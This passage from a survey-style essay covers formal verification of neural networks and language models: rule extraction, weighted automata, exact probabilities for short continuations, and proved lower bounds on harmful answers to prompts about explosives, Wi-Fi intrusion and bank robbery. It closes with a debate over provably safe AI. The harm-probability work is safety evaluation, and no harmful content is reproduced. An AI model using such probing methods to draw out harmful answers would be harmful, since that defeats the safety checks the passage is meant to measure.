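A correct rule may still be too long for a person to use. NN2Rules needed 12,802 rules to describe one class of a network with nine hidden units. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that for some transformers, the smallest equivalent automaton is doubly exponentially larger than the transformer. These transformers were specially constructed, but exact programs for ordinary small transformers also grow exponentially with the number of layers, as we saw in the previous section.

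Shorter rules about hidden units help a reader only if each unit stands for something a person can name. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that most units in language models are understandable, contrary to the standard view that they mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of the units in one open language model have one main function, if we treat positive and negative outputs separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) similarly found that a unit rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

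If this is right, rules about units in language models could be much easier to read than researchers had assumed. They would be no easier to prove, because the solver has to handle the same arithmetic whatever the units mean. A unit with a "main job" may also have exceptions, and a single exception can make an exact rule false.

### Weighted automata

Agarwal and colleagues try to replace a transformer with a weighted automaton, which has a number on each transition between states. The automaton scores a text by multiplying the numbers along each path that spells it and adding the products. Standard algorithms can then compare two automata or check their properties.

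The first step is to rewrite attention as a recurrent calculation. An attention head's output is a weighted sum of token values divided by the sum of the weights, where each weight is the exponential of a token's score. Both sums can be computed one token at a time. Suppose three tokens have values of 5, 1 and 3 and weights of 2, 1 and 1. The sums are 10 and 2 after the first token, 11 and 3 after the second, and 14 and 4 after the third, so the output is 14/4 = 3.5. (The paper's formulas divide by the second sum twice, but removing one of the divisions fixes this.) One difficulty is that the scores depend on the last token, so the calculation needs either that token in advance or separate sums for every token it might be.

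The next step is to build a table with a row for every beginning of a text and a column for every ending. Each cell contains the network's output for the combined text. If every row is a weighted sum of the same r rows, an automaton with r states matches the network exactly on texts up to the chosen length. Otherwise, the r-state automaton approximates the network with bounded error.

The table grows exponentially with the length of the text. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a table for beginnings and endings of up to two tokens would have about 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. The construction also covers only a single attention layer, and Agarwal and colleagues have not tried it on a real transformer.

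### Exact probabilities for short continuations

Other methods run the model as it is and compute exact results for a small part of what it might write. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of possible continuations from a fixed prompt. At each step, they keep only the most likely tokens and group the others into a single "rest" branch. A program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability that a kept continuation has a given property.

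One study tested models with up to about 7 billion parameters and looked between two and ten tokens ahead. One prompt was "The player won because", followed by five more tokens. At each step, the method kept tokens until their combined probability reached 80%, up to a maximum of 15 tokens. For Mistral-7B, this produced about 255,000 states and took more than 13 hours. The probability of a continuation that leaned towards male words was 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female words.

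These probabilities are exact for the continuations in the tree, but only lower bounds for the model itself. If each step covers 80% of the probability, five steps might cover as little as 33%, and the limit of 15 tokens can reduce this further. The tree for Gemma-7B had only 94 states, and both probabilities were zero. Gemma-7B could still use gendered words after the prompt, because they could appear in the "rest" branch.

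The method works better when a few continuations are very likely. After the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, the probability that the next five tokens closely matched the original was at least 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B.

### Proving that harm is possible

Nazeri and colleagues build a similar tree and search it to find the probability that the model gives a harmful answer of at most 128 tokens to a fixed prompt. Once part of an answer counts as harmful, every continuation does too, so the search adds that branch's entire probability to the total and moves on. The total is always a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, however much of the tree remains unexplored.

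To choose branches, they compare the model's internal state with its average state for known harmful and harmless answers. A bad comparison makes the search less efficient but cannot make the limit wrong. The table shows results when the model samples from its 20 likeliest tokens at each step. The search and the random sampling could each generate about 1,000 tokens:

| Model | Prompt asks about | Proved lower limit | Upper limit from sampling (95% confidence) |
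|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | Ingredients of an explosive, for authorised use | 3 × 10^−14 | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ingredients of an explosive, for a bomb | 4 × 10^−7 | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Software to break into Wi-Fi | 4 × 10^−8 | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | How to rob a bank | 2 × 10^−8 | 12% |

The lower limits prove that each model can give an answer that counts as harmful, although random sampling found none. They don't show that such answers are common, and they can never show that a model is safe. Showing safety requires the upper limits, which are statistical and very loose because 1,000 tokens make so few complete answers. Phi-4's upper limit of 28% is based on only 11 answers, none of them harmful. Getting it below one in a million at the same confidence would require about 3.7 million answers with none harmful.

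Each result also covers only one prompt. Feng and Stiller prove that guaranteeing a limit on the probability of a leak for every prompt is generally harder than answering the yes/no question. Even for one prompt, guaranteeing this limit can require counting all the random choices that lead to a leak.

### Could proof ever cover such models?

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that proof is the only path to controllable general AI and will soon be feasible. They want to use AI to extract what a network has learned, rewrite it as an ordinary program and find a proof that the program meets its specification. This plan does not rely on a solver that can handle a whole language model. Finding the proof may be very hard, but a small, trusted program can check it, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. MIPS, which Tegmark helped develop, is an early version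 of the extraction step.

According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, such a guarantee would need a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification, assuming the model of the world is right. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm.

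*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed proof system can certify every safe case, however much computing power is available, because some cases contain too much information for it. This is a weak objection to Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because a developer doesn't need to certify every safe system and could deploy only those with a proof.

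A more serious objection, from Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), is that proofs are about symbols, and they apply to the world only if the symbols describe it accurately. For the most worrying threats, the world is too complex to model and too hard to measure. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, for example, would require predicting what any DNA sequence might do in a human body. One could prove that the machine never makes a sequence on a fixed list, but the list, like a list of forbidden words, would miss anything harmful that isn't on it.

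Dickson also doubted that AI would make formal verification much easier in time to help. That objection looks weaker now that AI systems can write computer-checked proofs of major mathematical results. But better proof-finding does not provide an accurate model of the world or a definition of harm.

So far, the experiments support Dickson's caution about today's language models, but they do not refute Tegmark and Omohundro, who propose deploying something other than these models. Somani's experience fits their approach, since the proof became possible only after a program replaced part of the network. It is unclear how far this approach can go, because MIPS failed on almost half of its small tasks and nobody has extracted a program that can do what a large language model does.
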